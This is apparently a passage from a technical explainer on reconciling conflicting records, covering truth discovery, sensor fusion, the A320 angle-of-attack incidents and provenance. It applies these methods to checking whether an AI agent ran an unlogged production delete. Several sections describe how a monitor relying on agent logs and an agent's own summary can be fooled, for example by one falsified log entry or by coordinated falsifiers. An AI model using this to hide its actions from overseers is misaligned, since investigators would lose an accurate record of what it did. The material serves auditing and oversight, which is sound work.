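The resulting numbers can rank claims, but they are not probabilities. With γ at 0.1 and no similar values, a claim with one supporter of reliability 0.8 has a confidence of 54%, and a claim with two such supporters has 58%. Opposing sources don't reduce a claim's confidence, so two incompatible answers can both have more than 50%. In a small example from Waguih and Berti-Équille, four sources list the employers of four researchers, and one source is right about all of them. TruthFinder gave all four sources the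 same reliability and found the correct employer for only one researcher.

CRH (conflict resolution on heterogeneous data) estimates the truths and a weight *w*ₛ for each source *s* by minimizing the sum of *w*ₛ*D*ₛ over all sources, where *D*ₛ is the total distance between the source's answers and the estimated truths. For a category, the distance is 0 if the answer matches the estimated truth and 1 if it doesn't. For a number, it can be the squared difference. CRH can therefore combine row counts and yes-or-no answers in one calculation.

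Setting every weight to zero would minimize the sum trivially, so CRH requires the values of e^(−*w*ₛ) to add up to 1. The best weights for a given set of truths are then

*w*ₛ = −ln(*D*ₛ / total distance of all sources)

A source that accounts for half the disagreement gets a weight of 0.69, and one that accounts for 1% gets 4.6. The algorithm starts with a vote or an average, calculates the weights, recalculates the truths as weighted votes or weighted averages, and repeats the last two steps.

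CRH and the Dawid–Skene method differ on the table above. Compared with the majority vote, A and B have one mismatch each and C, D and E have two each, for a total of eight. CRH therefore gives A and B weights of ln 8 ≈ 2.08 and the others ln 4 ≈ 1.39. On question 6, "no" and "yes" then tie exactly, with a total weight of 4.16 each. If the program breaks the tie in favour of "no", A and B have no mismatches left and their weights become infinite. If it breaks the tie in favour of "yes", the answers and weights stay the same in the next round. The answer to the disputed question can thus depend on the choice of algorithm, or even on the tie-breaking rule.

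### Results on real data

Waguih and Berti-Équille compared twelve algorithms on five real data sets about books, flights, weather, city populations and biographies. A different algorithm did best on each. The best algorithm's precision (the share of values it accepted that were correct) was on average 0.032 higher than majority voting's. Most of that gain came from the flight data, where the difference was 0.09, while on the biographies it was only 0.002. An investigator with new data would not know in advance which algorithm would do best, so the realistic gain is smaller.

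They also generated 9,120 artificial data sets, each with 50 sources and 1,000 items, so that they knew every true answer. When most sources were reliable, all the algorithms did well. When 80% of the sources always gave false answers and there were few different answers to choose from, none of the algorithms did significantly better than guessing. With many different answers, some improved, presumably because the false answers were scattered while the true ones agreed. This suggests that the algorithms would do poorly on questions such as whether a delete took place when most sources are wrong, because every wrong source gives the same answer.

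The flight data came from Li and colleagues, whose deep-web study also covered stocks. They collected data on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites on every weekday in July 2011, and on 1,200 flights from 38 websites every day that December. For flights, the airlines' sites provided the correct answers. For stocks, the researchers took a vote among five popular financial sites, which could also be wrong. The table shows how many values each method got right on one day.

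| Method | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| AccuFormatAttr, which estimates a separate reliability for each type of value | 93.0% | 83.3% |
| AccuCopy, which discounts answers that sources seem to have copied | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| Majority voting without the known copiers | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| TruthFinder with measured source accuracies | 92.3% | 95.7% |

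Over the full month, AccuFormatAttr averaged 94.1% on stocks, compared with 92.2% for voting, and AccuCopy averaged 98.7% on flights, compared with 88.7% for voting. But neither was best on both data sets, and AccuCopy did worse than voting on stocks. It counted nearly correct prices as errors, so it wrongly classified accurate sites that shared those prices as copiers.

TruthFinder was much less accurate than simple voting on flight data. Several groups of websites took their data from a common supplier, and the two largest groups were right only 71% and 53% of the time. Because the sites in these groups agreed with each other, the algorithm raised its estimate of their reliability and lowered its estimate for the sites with correct times. When Li and colleagues instead gave it accuracies measured against the airlines' data, it did much better than voting. Voting after removing the known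 copiers also gave most of the benefit of the best algorithm.

More sources did not always help either. When the researchers added websites in order of quality, results were best with around five websites for stocks and nine for flights, and most methods then got worse. In seven of the 20 errors they examined in AccuCopy's flight results, more than half of the sources were wrong.

### Language models as readers and as sources

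Language models can replace the algorithm. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) gave the conflicting values for one book, film or flight at a time to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and asked it for the correct ones. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values returned. The best prompts scored 0.782 on books, 0.817 on films and 0.912 on flights, compared with 0.696, 0.796 and 0.821 for the best of four conventional methods.

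A model could have memorized flight timetables from its training data, so Kucuk and colleagues replaced the flight numbers with neutral labels. The best score fell only to 0.905, and they conclude that the model relied mainly on patterns of agreement among the sources. Unlike truth discovery algorithms, the model could not work out which websites were accurate across flights, because it was given one flight at a time. Part of its advantage probably came from recognizing the same time in different formats, which the conventional methods counted as different values. Li and colleagues had standardized the formats before running their algorithms.

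The results also depended heavily on the wording and the model. On books, prompts that used the words "entities" and "values" instead of "books" and "authors" scored between 0.38 and 0.53, worse than the best conventional method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than GPT-4o-mini on books but scored only 0.336 on flights, where it returned about a fifth of the correct values. The researchers had chosen the prompts based on their results with GPT-4o-mini, so this is weak evidence about which model is better, but it does show that a monitor needs retesting when its model changes.

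Truth discovery algorithms can also be applied to conflicting answers from language models. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) had 13 agents answer multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. The agents ran on five small open models, with different prompts, retrieval or repeated sampling. On 160 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, majority voting was right 62.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% for CRH, 52.5% for TruthFinder and 50.0% for the Dawid–Skene method.

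The cause was six agents that ran on the same model, Llama 3.2. None of them was right more than 49% of the time, but they often agreed with one another. The Dawid–Skene answers matched the group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and the method ranked these agents as the most reliable. On artificial data from 13 independent agents, the same program scored 99.2%, compared with 97.8% for majority voting. So the method worked, but the related agents violated its assumption of independence.

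Berti-Equille's own algorithm counts a group of related agents as roughly one vote, and it reached 71.6% on MMLU without any known answers. But if the largest group is also the most accurate, reducing its influence usually makes the results worse, and Berti-Equille found no way to tell whether this is so without checking some answers. Twenty known answers removed most of the difficulty. Picking the agent that did best on those twenty questions beat every algorithm on three of the four benchmarks.

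### How well agent logs fit

These algorithms need many comparable claims from each source, roughly constant reliability across those claims, and sources that are right more often than wrong. Records of routine commands may meet these conditions. If the harness, a network gateway and an operating-system probe each record thousands of the same commands, a company could apply the three-source calculation across many runs to estimate how often each one loses an entry. This works only if the three don't fail together, as they might when the machine is overloaded.

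The event that matters in an investigation is rare, so a source's accuracy on routine events may be a poor guide to it. If an algorithm rates a harness log as right on 9,999 of 10,000 routine commands, the log gets a log-odds weight of 9.2. Two independent records that are each right 98% of the time have a combined weight of 7.8. If both show a production delete that the harness log lacks, the algorithm will find that there was no delete, and then count the missing entry as another correct result for the harness log. Whoever writes the log could therefore hide the delete by falsifying only that entry.

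One possible remedy is to estimate a separate reliability for production deletes, but a harness may log only a handful of them in a year, which is too few for any of these calculations. Estimating reliability separately by data type raised accuracy on Li and colleagues' stock data, which had thousands of prices and so enough data to split up, but lowered it slightly on their flight data.

Reliability can also change suddenly. Most of the websites that Li and colleagues followed had steady accuracy over the month. But one stock site had stopped updating its data on June 1 while it continued to serve pages, and in July only 6% of its values were right. An algorithm that had learned the site's accuracy in May would have given it far too much weight. A log that stops receiving events after a software update poses the same risk.

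The honest-majority condition is hard to check because records of a run often share an origin. In the table of six questions, suppose question 6 asks whether the agent's run deleted production rows. A is the harness log, and B is the agent's closing summary, which the model wrote from the tool results the harness gave it. C, D and E are separate outside records that make more mistakes on routine matters. A and B agree on everything because B repeats A. The Dawid–Skene method still gives a 98.7% probability that no deletion took place, because it uses only the answers and ignores where they came from. If we drop B and keep the other accuracies unchanged, the first round gives odds of 8 to 5 in favour of a deletion.

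The algorithms that Waguih and Berti-Équille studied take only positive claims as input, so a source's failure to mention something doesn't count as a denial. But if a log is supposed to be complete, a missing command is evidence that the agent didn't run it. Most of the algorithms also assume that each question has exactly one true answer, while a question such as "which commands did the agent run?" can have several.

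*Discovering Multiple Truths with a Hybrid Model* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that estimates both how many true values there are and which ones they are. It also measures how often a source provides a value when one exists. In the paper's example, three sources name four pieces of ice hockey equipment, of which only the helmet and the stick are correct. An algorithm that assumes one true answer gives these two a probability of 47% each. One that evaluates every item separately gives them 63%, but also accepts boots and skis at 54%. The hybrid algorithm gives the correct items 92% and the others 8%. A monitor could use the same method to work out which commands a run included, if it had a good estimate of how often each log omits a command.

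Timing limits the use of all these methods during a run. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that truth discovery calculates its estimates from a whole collection of claims, whereas memory shared by several agents must accept or reject each new entry immediately. A monitor that may have to stop a deletion before it runs must also decide immediately. It could use accuracies estimated from earlier runs, but these would describe how accurate the logs are in routine operation.

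Checking a small sample by hand therefore seems a better use of an investigator's time than trying a more elaborate algorithm. The sample should come from the kind of event in dispute. Disagreements among the logs can help investigators choose cases, but the sample should also include cases where all the logs agree, because records with a common origin can all be wrong.

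## Sensor fusion with faulty instruments

Truth discovery algorithms use many claims to learn how reliable each source is, but a flight computer or reactor controller has to act on a handful of readings of one quantity, many times a minute. Engineers therefore often assume a limit on how many sensors are wrong, such as at most one of three, and look for methods that work whenever that limit holds. These methods are part of *sensor fusion*, which combines several instruments' readings into one estimate. Sensor fusion offers firmer guarantees than truth discovery, but many of these guarantees rely on physical facts that have no equivalent in an agent's log.

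### Marzullo's intervals

Engineers know roughly how precise a working thermometer is, so they can treat its reading as an interval. A reading of 10 degrees from a thermometer accurate to within 2 degrees becomes [8, 12]. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, asks which range must contain the true value if at most *f* of *n* sensors are incorrect.

At least *n* − *f* sensors are correct, and the true value lies in all of their intervals, so a point in fewer than *n* − *f* intervals can't be the true value. The method finds the smallest and largest points that lie in at least *n* − *f* intervals and returns the range between them.

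Suppose three thermometers report the intervals [8, 12], [11, 13] and [14, 15], and at most one is faulty. The true temperature must lie in at least two of the intervals, so it is between 11 and 12. The third interval lies outside this range, so the third thermometer is faulty.

The result depends heavily on the assumed limit on the number of faulty thermometers. If two may be faulty, the true value need only lie in one interval, and the result widens to [8, 15]. If none may be faulty, there is no result, because no point lies in all three intervals. Readings can thus show that a limit is too low but not that it is high enough, since these three are compatible with either one fault or two.

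The method doesn't always identify the faulty sensor. Suppose the readings are [0, 4], [3, 9] and [8, 12], again with at most one fault. The true value is either between 3 and 4 or between 8 and 9, so either the first or the third sensor is wrong, but the readings don't show which. Because the control program expects a single range, Marzullo's method returns [3, 9], which includes the impossible values between 4 and 8.

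Marzullo proves that if *f* sensors are faulty and they make up fewer than half of the total, the fused interval is no wider than the (2*f* + 1)th narrowest input interval. With three sensors and one fault, the fused interval is therefore no wider than the widest input. If half or more of the sensors may be faulty, it can be wider than every input.

The interval that sets this bound may come from a faulty sensor, such as a broken thermometer that reports a range of 700 degrees. If nothing limits the width of a faulty sensor's interval, *n* must be greater than 3*f* to guarantee that the result is no wider than some correct sensor's interval, so tolerating one fault takes at least four sensors. Far fewer sensors are needed when every failed sensor can be recognized as failed, because one working sensor is then enough.

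Some sensors fail briefly and then recover. A program that reads sensors one after another could read each of these while it is failing, so *f* must cover every sensor that fails at any time during the reading. The same applies to an investigator who compares logs covering a whole day.

*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a machine-checked proof that the range always contains the true value if the limit holds. Rushby prefers a rule by Schmid and Schossmaier, though, because a small change in one reading can make Marzullo's result jump. If the third thermometer reported [13, 15] instead of [13.01, 15], the point 13 would lie in two intervals, and the result would grow from [11, 12] to [11, 13]. Schmid and Schossmaier's range runs from the (*f* + 1)th largest lower end to the (*f* + 1)th smallest upper end, which gives [11, 13] in both cases.

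Designers who use a range must also decide which mistake is worse. In Marzullo's examples, a relief valve should open if any pressure in the range is above the safe maximum, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. A catalyst should enter the vessel only if every pressure in the range is above the required minimum. Similarly, a monitor could pause a pending delete if the delete would reach production under any history that fits the records.

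### Outvoting faulty sources and agreeing about them

If correct sources all give the same answer, a trusted reader who sees every report needs 2*f* + 1 sources in total to outvote *f* faulty ones. At least *f* + 1 sources then give the correct answer, and at most *f* give a different one. With only 2*f* sources, the vote could tie.

Two sources can therefore reveal a fault but not locate it. Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019), by the avionics engineer Peter Lemme, explains that when two sensors disagree, an aircraft can safely switch off the function that uses them. To keep the function running, it needs a third sensor to break the tie.

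More sources are necessary when several parties must reach the same conclusion and a faulty source can send each of them different information. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) prove that, without signed messages, tolerating *f* faulty parties takes at least 3*f* + 1 parties in total. In their example, a commander sends an order to lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. Loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

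Three parties can't manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant claims to have received "retreat". There are two possibilities:

- The commander is loyal and the second lieutenant is lying. The first lieutenant must attack.
- The commander is the traitor and sent the two lieutenants different orders. The second lieutenant is telling the truth.

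The first lieutenant can't distinguish these cases and so must attack in both. If the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant must retreat by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant has three versions of the order, one from the commander and one from each of the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants hold the same three versions and reach the same decision. If a lieutenant is the traitor, the loyal ones each have two true versions out of three. Signatures also solve the problem, because a lieutenant can't forge the commander's order, and a commander who signs two different orders leaves proof.

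*Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) assumes that a working sensor gives every agent the same measurement, while a faulty one may give each agent a different measurement. A monitor that reads every agent log directly is in the position of the trusted reader. If several monitors each read some of the logs and report to the others, they need either more parties or signed records.

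### Unknown correlation and extreme conflict

Working instruments also make small errors, and combining them reduces the error most when the errors are independent. If two estimates have error covariance matrices *P*₁ and *P*₂, which hold the variances of their errors and how those errors vary together, the standard formula for independent errors is

*P*⁻¹ = *P*₁⁻¹ + *P*₂⁻¹

Often nobody knows whether the errors are independent. *Covariance intersection*, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, replaces the sum with a weighted average:

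*P*⁻¹ = *ωP*₁⁻¹ + (1 − *ω*)*P*₂⁻¹, with *ω* between 0 and 1

Suppose two trackers locate a ship. The first has an error variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and the second has the reverse. The formula for independent errors gives a combined variance of 0.8 in each direction. Covariance intersection with *ω* = ½ gives 1.6. Both methods return the same position here and differ only in the variance they assign to it. If the two trackers' errors in each direction always rise and fall together, the true variance is 1.44, which is far more than 0.8 but less than 1.6.

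The larger figure is safe for every possible correlation, provided neither tracker's error estimate is too low. It is too cautious when the errors are independent. An investigator faces the same choice when two logs that are each right 90% of the time both record a delete. With even prior odds, the probability of a delete is 98.8% if the logs' errors are independent, but 90% if one log is a copy of the other.

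Dempster–Shafer theory lets a source assign part of its belief to a set of possibilities, as when the evidence narrows the answer to three candidates but doesn't distinguish between them. To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their beliefs pair by pair and assigns each product to the possibilities that both sets share. It discards the products of pairs that share none and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

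In Lotfi Zadeh's 1979 counterexample to Dempster's rule, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so the rule discards 99.99% of the combined belief and concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour.

Defenders of the rule can reply that each doctor has completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis, so the conclusion follows from the inputs. The result changes greatly if each doctor lowers the 99% to 98% and leaves 1% for "any of the three". Meningitis and concussion then get 49% each and the tumour only 1.5%. A monitor that combines logs this way should therefore never treat a log as infallible, and should report how much conflict it discarded.

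### Checking readings against a model of the system

Engineers can also compare a sensor's readings with what the system could physically have done. Marzullo describes a controller for a train on a track with sensors that detect when the train passes. The controller uses the train's starting position and its own past commands to calculate where the train should be. It can use this calculation, a "model sensor", to detect some failures of the track sensors.

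*Secure state estimation* extends this approach to sensors that an attacker may control. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study linear systems, which in the simplest case without noise follow two equations:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *x* is the state of the system, for example a vehicle's position and speed, and *A* describes how the state changes in one step. The sensor readings are *y*, *C* describes what each sensor measures, and *e* is what the attacker adds to the readings. As *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) explains, the entries of *e* are zero for every sensor the attacker doesn't control. The aim is to recover *x* from the corrupted readings, which is harder than detecting an attack.

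Suppose a vehicle moves at a constant but unknown speed, and three sensors measure its position every second. Two of them report 0, 10 and 20 metres. If the third reports 0, 10 and 35, no constant speed fits its readings, so they must be false regardless of what the other sensors report. If it reports 5, 15 and 25, its readings are plausible on their own, and only comparing them with the other two sensors' readings can reveal that they are false. An attacker who knows how the vehicle moves can always choose false readings that are plausible on their own.

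Recovery is impossible once the attacker controls half the sensors, just as it is when half the data is false, because either half could be the genuine one.

A system's state may be impossible to recover even when fewer than half its sensors are under attack. With *p* sensors, of which up to *q* are under attack, the state is recoverable if and only if every set of *p* − 2*q* sensors is enough to determine it. Suppose two explanations fit the readings, each treating at most *q* sensors as attacked. At least *p* − 2*q* sensors are then treated as sound in both, and if those sensors determine the state, both explanations must give the same state.

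The number of uncompromised sensors matters less than what they measure. Suppose a vehicle has four speed sensors and one position sensor. An attacker who adds 5 metres to every position reading goes undetected, even though four of the five sensors are uncompromised, because those four measure only speed.

Identifying the corrupted sensors can also take a lot of computation, because there are 15,504 ways to choose five sensors from 20. Fawzi and colleagues propose an efficient algorithm based on methods from error correction. With only four or five records of an agent's run, an investigator can try every combination.

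### Two flights with frozen sensors

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its long axis and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings stall. Airbus A320-family aircraft measure it with three small vanes, and their computers use the readings to prevent stalls. On each of two flights, two of the vanes froze at similar angles while the third still worked.

On November 27, 2008, an A320 flying as XL Airways Germany 888T crashed into the sea off the French coast, killing all seven people on board. According to *Information Sheet I* from BEA, the French accident investigator, the crew lost control while checking the stall protection. Sensors 1 and 2 had stopped moving at about 32,000 feet.

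*Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) reproduces findings from the BEA's final report. Three days before the flight, someone rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the cruise, fixing them at angles of 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The aircraft's monitoring gave no warning because the two sensors froze at almost the same time and nearly the same angle. At about 3,000 feet, the crew slowed down and waited for the protection to act, but the frozen sensors had disabled it. The stall warning sounded at about the right angle, so the BEA concludes that sensor 3 was working at that moment.

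On November 5, 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, lost about 4,000 feet over northern Spain before its crew stopped the descent. The German investigator, BFU (2015), gives this sequence in its interim report:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56 | Sensor 1 stays at 4.2 degrees |
| 07:57 | Sensor 2 stays at 4.6 degrees |
| 08:03:52 | The crew disengages the autopilot, and the stall protection orders the nose down |
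| 08:04:54 | The flight-control computers reject sensor 3 |
| 08:05:20 | The aircraft is stable at about 27,000 feet while the commander keeps pulling back on the stick |
| 08:36 | The crew switches off the unit that processes sensor 3, which has no effect |
| 08:52 | Technicians on the ground suggest that sensors 1 and 2 may have frozen |
| 08:59 | The crew switches off the unit for sensor 2 and no longer has to pull back |

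Satcom Guru's description of both events as two failed sensors outvoting a good one is only partly right for 2014. The computers compared each sensor's reading with the average of all three, but used only sensors 1 and 2 in their calculations as long as those two passed this test. The protection pushed the nose down because the permitted angle, which falls as the aircraft speeds up, had dropped below the frozen readings. The computers rejected sensor 3 a minute later, so the vote didn't cause the dive. It did mislead the diagnosis, because the failure message the crew reported named sensor 3, the good one. For 2008, the findings Albright reproduces show that the frozen sensors disabled the protection, but not that the computers rejected sensor 3.

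Comparing each sensor with the average was bound to favour the frozen pair. If the true angle was 1.4 degrees, the average of 4.2, 4.6 and 1.4 is 3.4. The correct sensor is then 2.0 degrees from the average, while the frozen ones are only 0.8 and 1.2 degrees from it. Marzullo's method would also have returned a wrong range, because it was limited to one faulty sensor and there were two.

Other evidence could have exposed the frozen sensors. In 2008, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two results disagreed, and a message to check the weight appeared, but nobody noticed it. The US Department of Transportation now requires certain A320-family aircraft to have newer computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. In the pilots' forum thread *A320 AOA*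 (2023), an anonymous contributor says the new test compares each sensor with the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight.

Lemme recommends tests of this kind over adding sensors. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, false angle-of-attack readings set off a chain of failures. Lemme argues that the aircraft could have detected the bad sensor without comparing it with another, before take-off in the first crash and within seconds of the fault in the second. Lemme thinks adding a third sensor without such tests might make the system more complex and less available.

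### What carries over to agent logs

Most records of an agent's actions have no error bound. A thermometer reading can be off by half a degree, but a log entry that says a delete command ran is either right or wrong. Marzullo's paper leaves yes-or-no sensors, such as one that shows whether a door is open, to later work. Without intervals to intersect, a reader can only count or weigh the records.

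There are also few limits on what an agent can do next. A train can't move ten kilometres in a second, but an agent can follow a harmless query with almost any other command. A program still can't read a file before it exists or use a session before opening it. Checking logs for such impossible sequences catches careless falsifications, but someone who knows these rules can easily falsify a log without breaking them.

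Timestamps are an exception because clocks have error bounds, and Marzullo's method grew out of work on synchronizing clocks. Suppose the harness records that at 14:05:10 the agent checked which database it was connected to, and the server records the delete at 14:05:13. If each clock may be off by up to two seconds, the check happened between 14:05:08 and 14:05:12 and the delete between 14:05:11 and 14:05:15. These ranges overlap, so the records don't show whether the agent checked first. If the clocks were accurate to within one second, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and the records would show that the check came first.

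Stored data can also provide constraints as strict as physical laws, which can expose errors even when the logs agree with each other. An account's closing balance must equal its opening balance plus credits minus debits. Similarly, if a production table had 12,000 rows at noon and the logs show 300 inserts and 40 deletes by midnight, it should then have 12,260 rows. If it has 11,860, either the logs omit a net loss of 400 rows or one of the counts is wrong.

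A hash of a table's contents can reveal changes that cancel out in a row count, such as 400 deleted rows and 400 invented ones, but it doesn't show how large the change was. To find the differences, an investigator can restore the last backup, replay every logged command on the copy and compare the result with the live database. This applies Marzullo's model sensor to data. The replay works only if the commands give the same result each time, and commands that use the current time or random numbers may not.

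The limit on faults is harder to apply to logs and records. Manufacturers can test how often a vane freezes, though one rinse disabled two vanes at once. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a harness, a gateway and a database log fail together, and none of the methods here estimates that rate from the readings. The next best option is to identify which failures could affect several records at once.

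Row counts, hashes and backups still can't show who deleted the production rows, because they are the same whoever used the shared account.

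## Independence and provenance of records

Agreement between two records is extra evidence only if each could have gone wrong separately. If fifty websites reprint one false story, a reader who counts websites will become confident in something false. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. The same problem occurs inside a company when a dashboard, a daily report and an incident ticket all repeat one harness log.

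### Independence given the truth

Two records are *conditionally independent* given the truth if, for a reader who already knows what happened, seeing one record would not help to predict the other. For reports *a* and *b*, this means that

P(*a* and *b* | truth) = P(*a* | truth) × P(*b* | truth)

The condition "given the truth" matters because accurate records agree with each other even when neither copies the other. If a gateway log and an audit log each record 99% of deletes, they will almost always match, even if they are independent. They would be dependent if they tended to be wrong on the same occasions.

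If two sources have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then both are wrong with probability

*e*₁*e*₂ + *r*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two AI models that accept the same false claim, and it applies equally to logs. The results below are for the earlier example of two logs that are each right 90% of the time and both record a delete. They assume even prior odds and logs that err equally often in both directions.

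| Error correlation | Both logs wrong | Probability that the delete happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

Records can share errors even when they differ in storage, format or author. Copies of a log in three data centres protect it against a broken disk, but if the harness never logged a call, the call is missing from all three. Converting the log to a spreadsheet doesn't restore the missing call. Two engineers who write separate incident reports from the same dashboard will both repeat any errors in the dashboard. Conversely, two copies of the same program on different machines may have nearly independent errors if they lose entries only through random network faults.

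A more useful test is to list what could make each record wrong and look for causes that the lists share, such as a common clock, a full disk or a software update. The two frozen sensors on the 2008 Airbus flight had such a shared cause, a single rinse of the aircraft.

### The effective number of sources

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of additional sources. If *n* sources have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single source. For *m* independent sources, it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

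*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten records with an error correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more records of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. Even at a correlation of 0.1, ten records count as only 5.3.

The formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance that a particular verdict is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. An average correlation can also hide how often every source is wrong at once. Suppose three logs are each wrong 10% of the time, and every pair has uncorrelated errors. If the logs were fully independent, all three would be wrong together 0.1% of the time, but the same error rates and pairwise correlations are also consistent with 0% or 1%. Chen (2026)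 proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, in general, pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together.

### How copies mislead, and how mistakes reveal them

Measuring error correlation requires knowing when the sources were wrong. Otherwise, an algorithm can count agreement between copies as evidence of accuracy, as happened in the three-source calculation, which rated a source and its exact copy as perfect.

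Partial copying also distorts the accuracy estimates. Suppose source 1 is right 90% of the time and source 2 80%, while source 3 copies half its answers from source 2 and finds the rest itself with 80% accuracy. The calculation then puts source 2 at 91% and source 1 at 79%, nearly reversing their true accuracies. If source 3 copied only about one answer in five, sources 1 and 2 would look equally accurate.

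Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), detect copying from the mistakes that sources share. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so accurate sources working independently often agree on the true answer but rarely on a false one.

Their model calculates the odds that one of two sources copies from the other. It uses the error rate *ε* of independent answers, the number *n* of possible false answers to each question, and the share *c* of a copier's answers that it copies. Each question that both sources answer multiplies the odds by one of three factors:

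- If they share a true answer, the factor is 1 + *cε*/(1 − *ε*).
- If they share a false answer, it is 1 − *c* + *cn*/*ε*.
- If their answers differ, it is 1 − *c*.

With the values Dong and colleagues used for their real data (*ε* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and *n* = 100), these factors are 1.2, 400 and 0.2. They also assumed a 20% prior probability of copying. Ten shared true answers would raise this to 61%, while a single shared false answer would raise it to 99%.

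The truth is unknown at the start, so the algorithm alternates between estimating which sources copy and estimating which answers are true. In a small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Source 1 is right about all of them, and sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3 with some changes. Majority voting gives the wrong employer for three researchers. For one of these, two sources list Google and three list "UW". The algorithm gives Google 1.85 votes and "UW" 1.25, so it chooses Google. Accounting only for copying gives four correct answers, and also estimating each source's accuracy gives all five.

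Dong and colleagues then tested their method on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores. For 100 books, they compared the results with the authors' names on the covers.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 71% |
| Estimating accuracy but ignoring copying | 79% |
| Detecting copying but ignoring accuracy | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with partial credit for similar lists | 89% |

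Among the 2,916 pairs of bookstores with at least ten books in common, the algorithm found 508 that were probably dependent. The evidence that these bookstores copied is indirect, mainly that the algorithm produced better author lists. Li and colleagues found that a later version of the method wrongly treated accurate websites as copiers when applied to stock prices.

The method is also weak against careful falsifiers. In simulations with 25 other sources, even 1,000 falsifiers couldn't change a single true answer if they copied everything from each other. But six could do it if each copied only half its answers and picked the rest at random. Four were enough if the source they copied was right about everything else and they copied 80% of its answers. Changing five answers this way took more than 700 falsifiers. Dong and colleagues conclude that their models prevent falsification in most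 cases. But the protection is weakest when falsifiers target a single answer, and an investigation may depend on one entry.

Many questions about agents, such as whether a delete ran, have only one possible false answer. Extending the formula to such questions gives a factor of 4.2 for a shared mistake instead of 400. Investigators should therefore look for shared errors in details that could have gone wrong in many ways, such as a misspelled file path, a wrong row count or a timestamp off by the same 37 seconds in two logs.

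### The PROV model

Investigators don't have to infer copying if someone recorded where each record came from, which is its provenance. The standard vocabulary for this is W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, sets technical standards for the web. The model has three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a table or a log.
- An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities. Running a script is an example.
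- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. PROV's agents can be people, organisations or any running software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

*Derivation* links an entity to the earlier entity it came from, as when a program converts a table into another format. An activity may use something that has no effect on what it produces. In W3C's example, an artist mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. The standard doesn't specify how to determine whether one entity derives from another.

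In the database example, suppose the harness builds the model's final prompt from its own log of the run. The four records then have the following provenance.

| Entity | Activity that generated it | Derived from | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Logging during the run | The agent's tool calls and the server's replies | The harness |
| Closing summary | The model's last call | The harness log | The AI agent |
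| Audit log | Logging on the server | The commands the server ran | The database server |
| Backup comparison | A run of the script | The latest backup and the live production tables | The company |

A reader can trace each record back to the event to see which ones could fail together. The summary is based on the harness log, so if the log lacks a production delete, the summary probably lacks it too. The two therefore count as one report on whether a production delete happened. The audit log and the backup comparison don't depend on the harness.

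All accurate records of a delete originate from the delete itself, and this shared origin is harmless. A shared source is a problem when it lies between the event and the records, because a fault there can affect all of them. The audit log and the backup comparison both depend on the database server, which wrote the log and supplied the live tables. But it seems unlikely that a fault would both add a false delete to the log and hide the matching rows from the comparison script.

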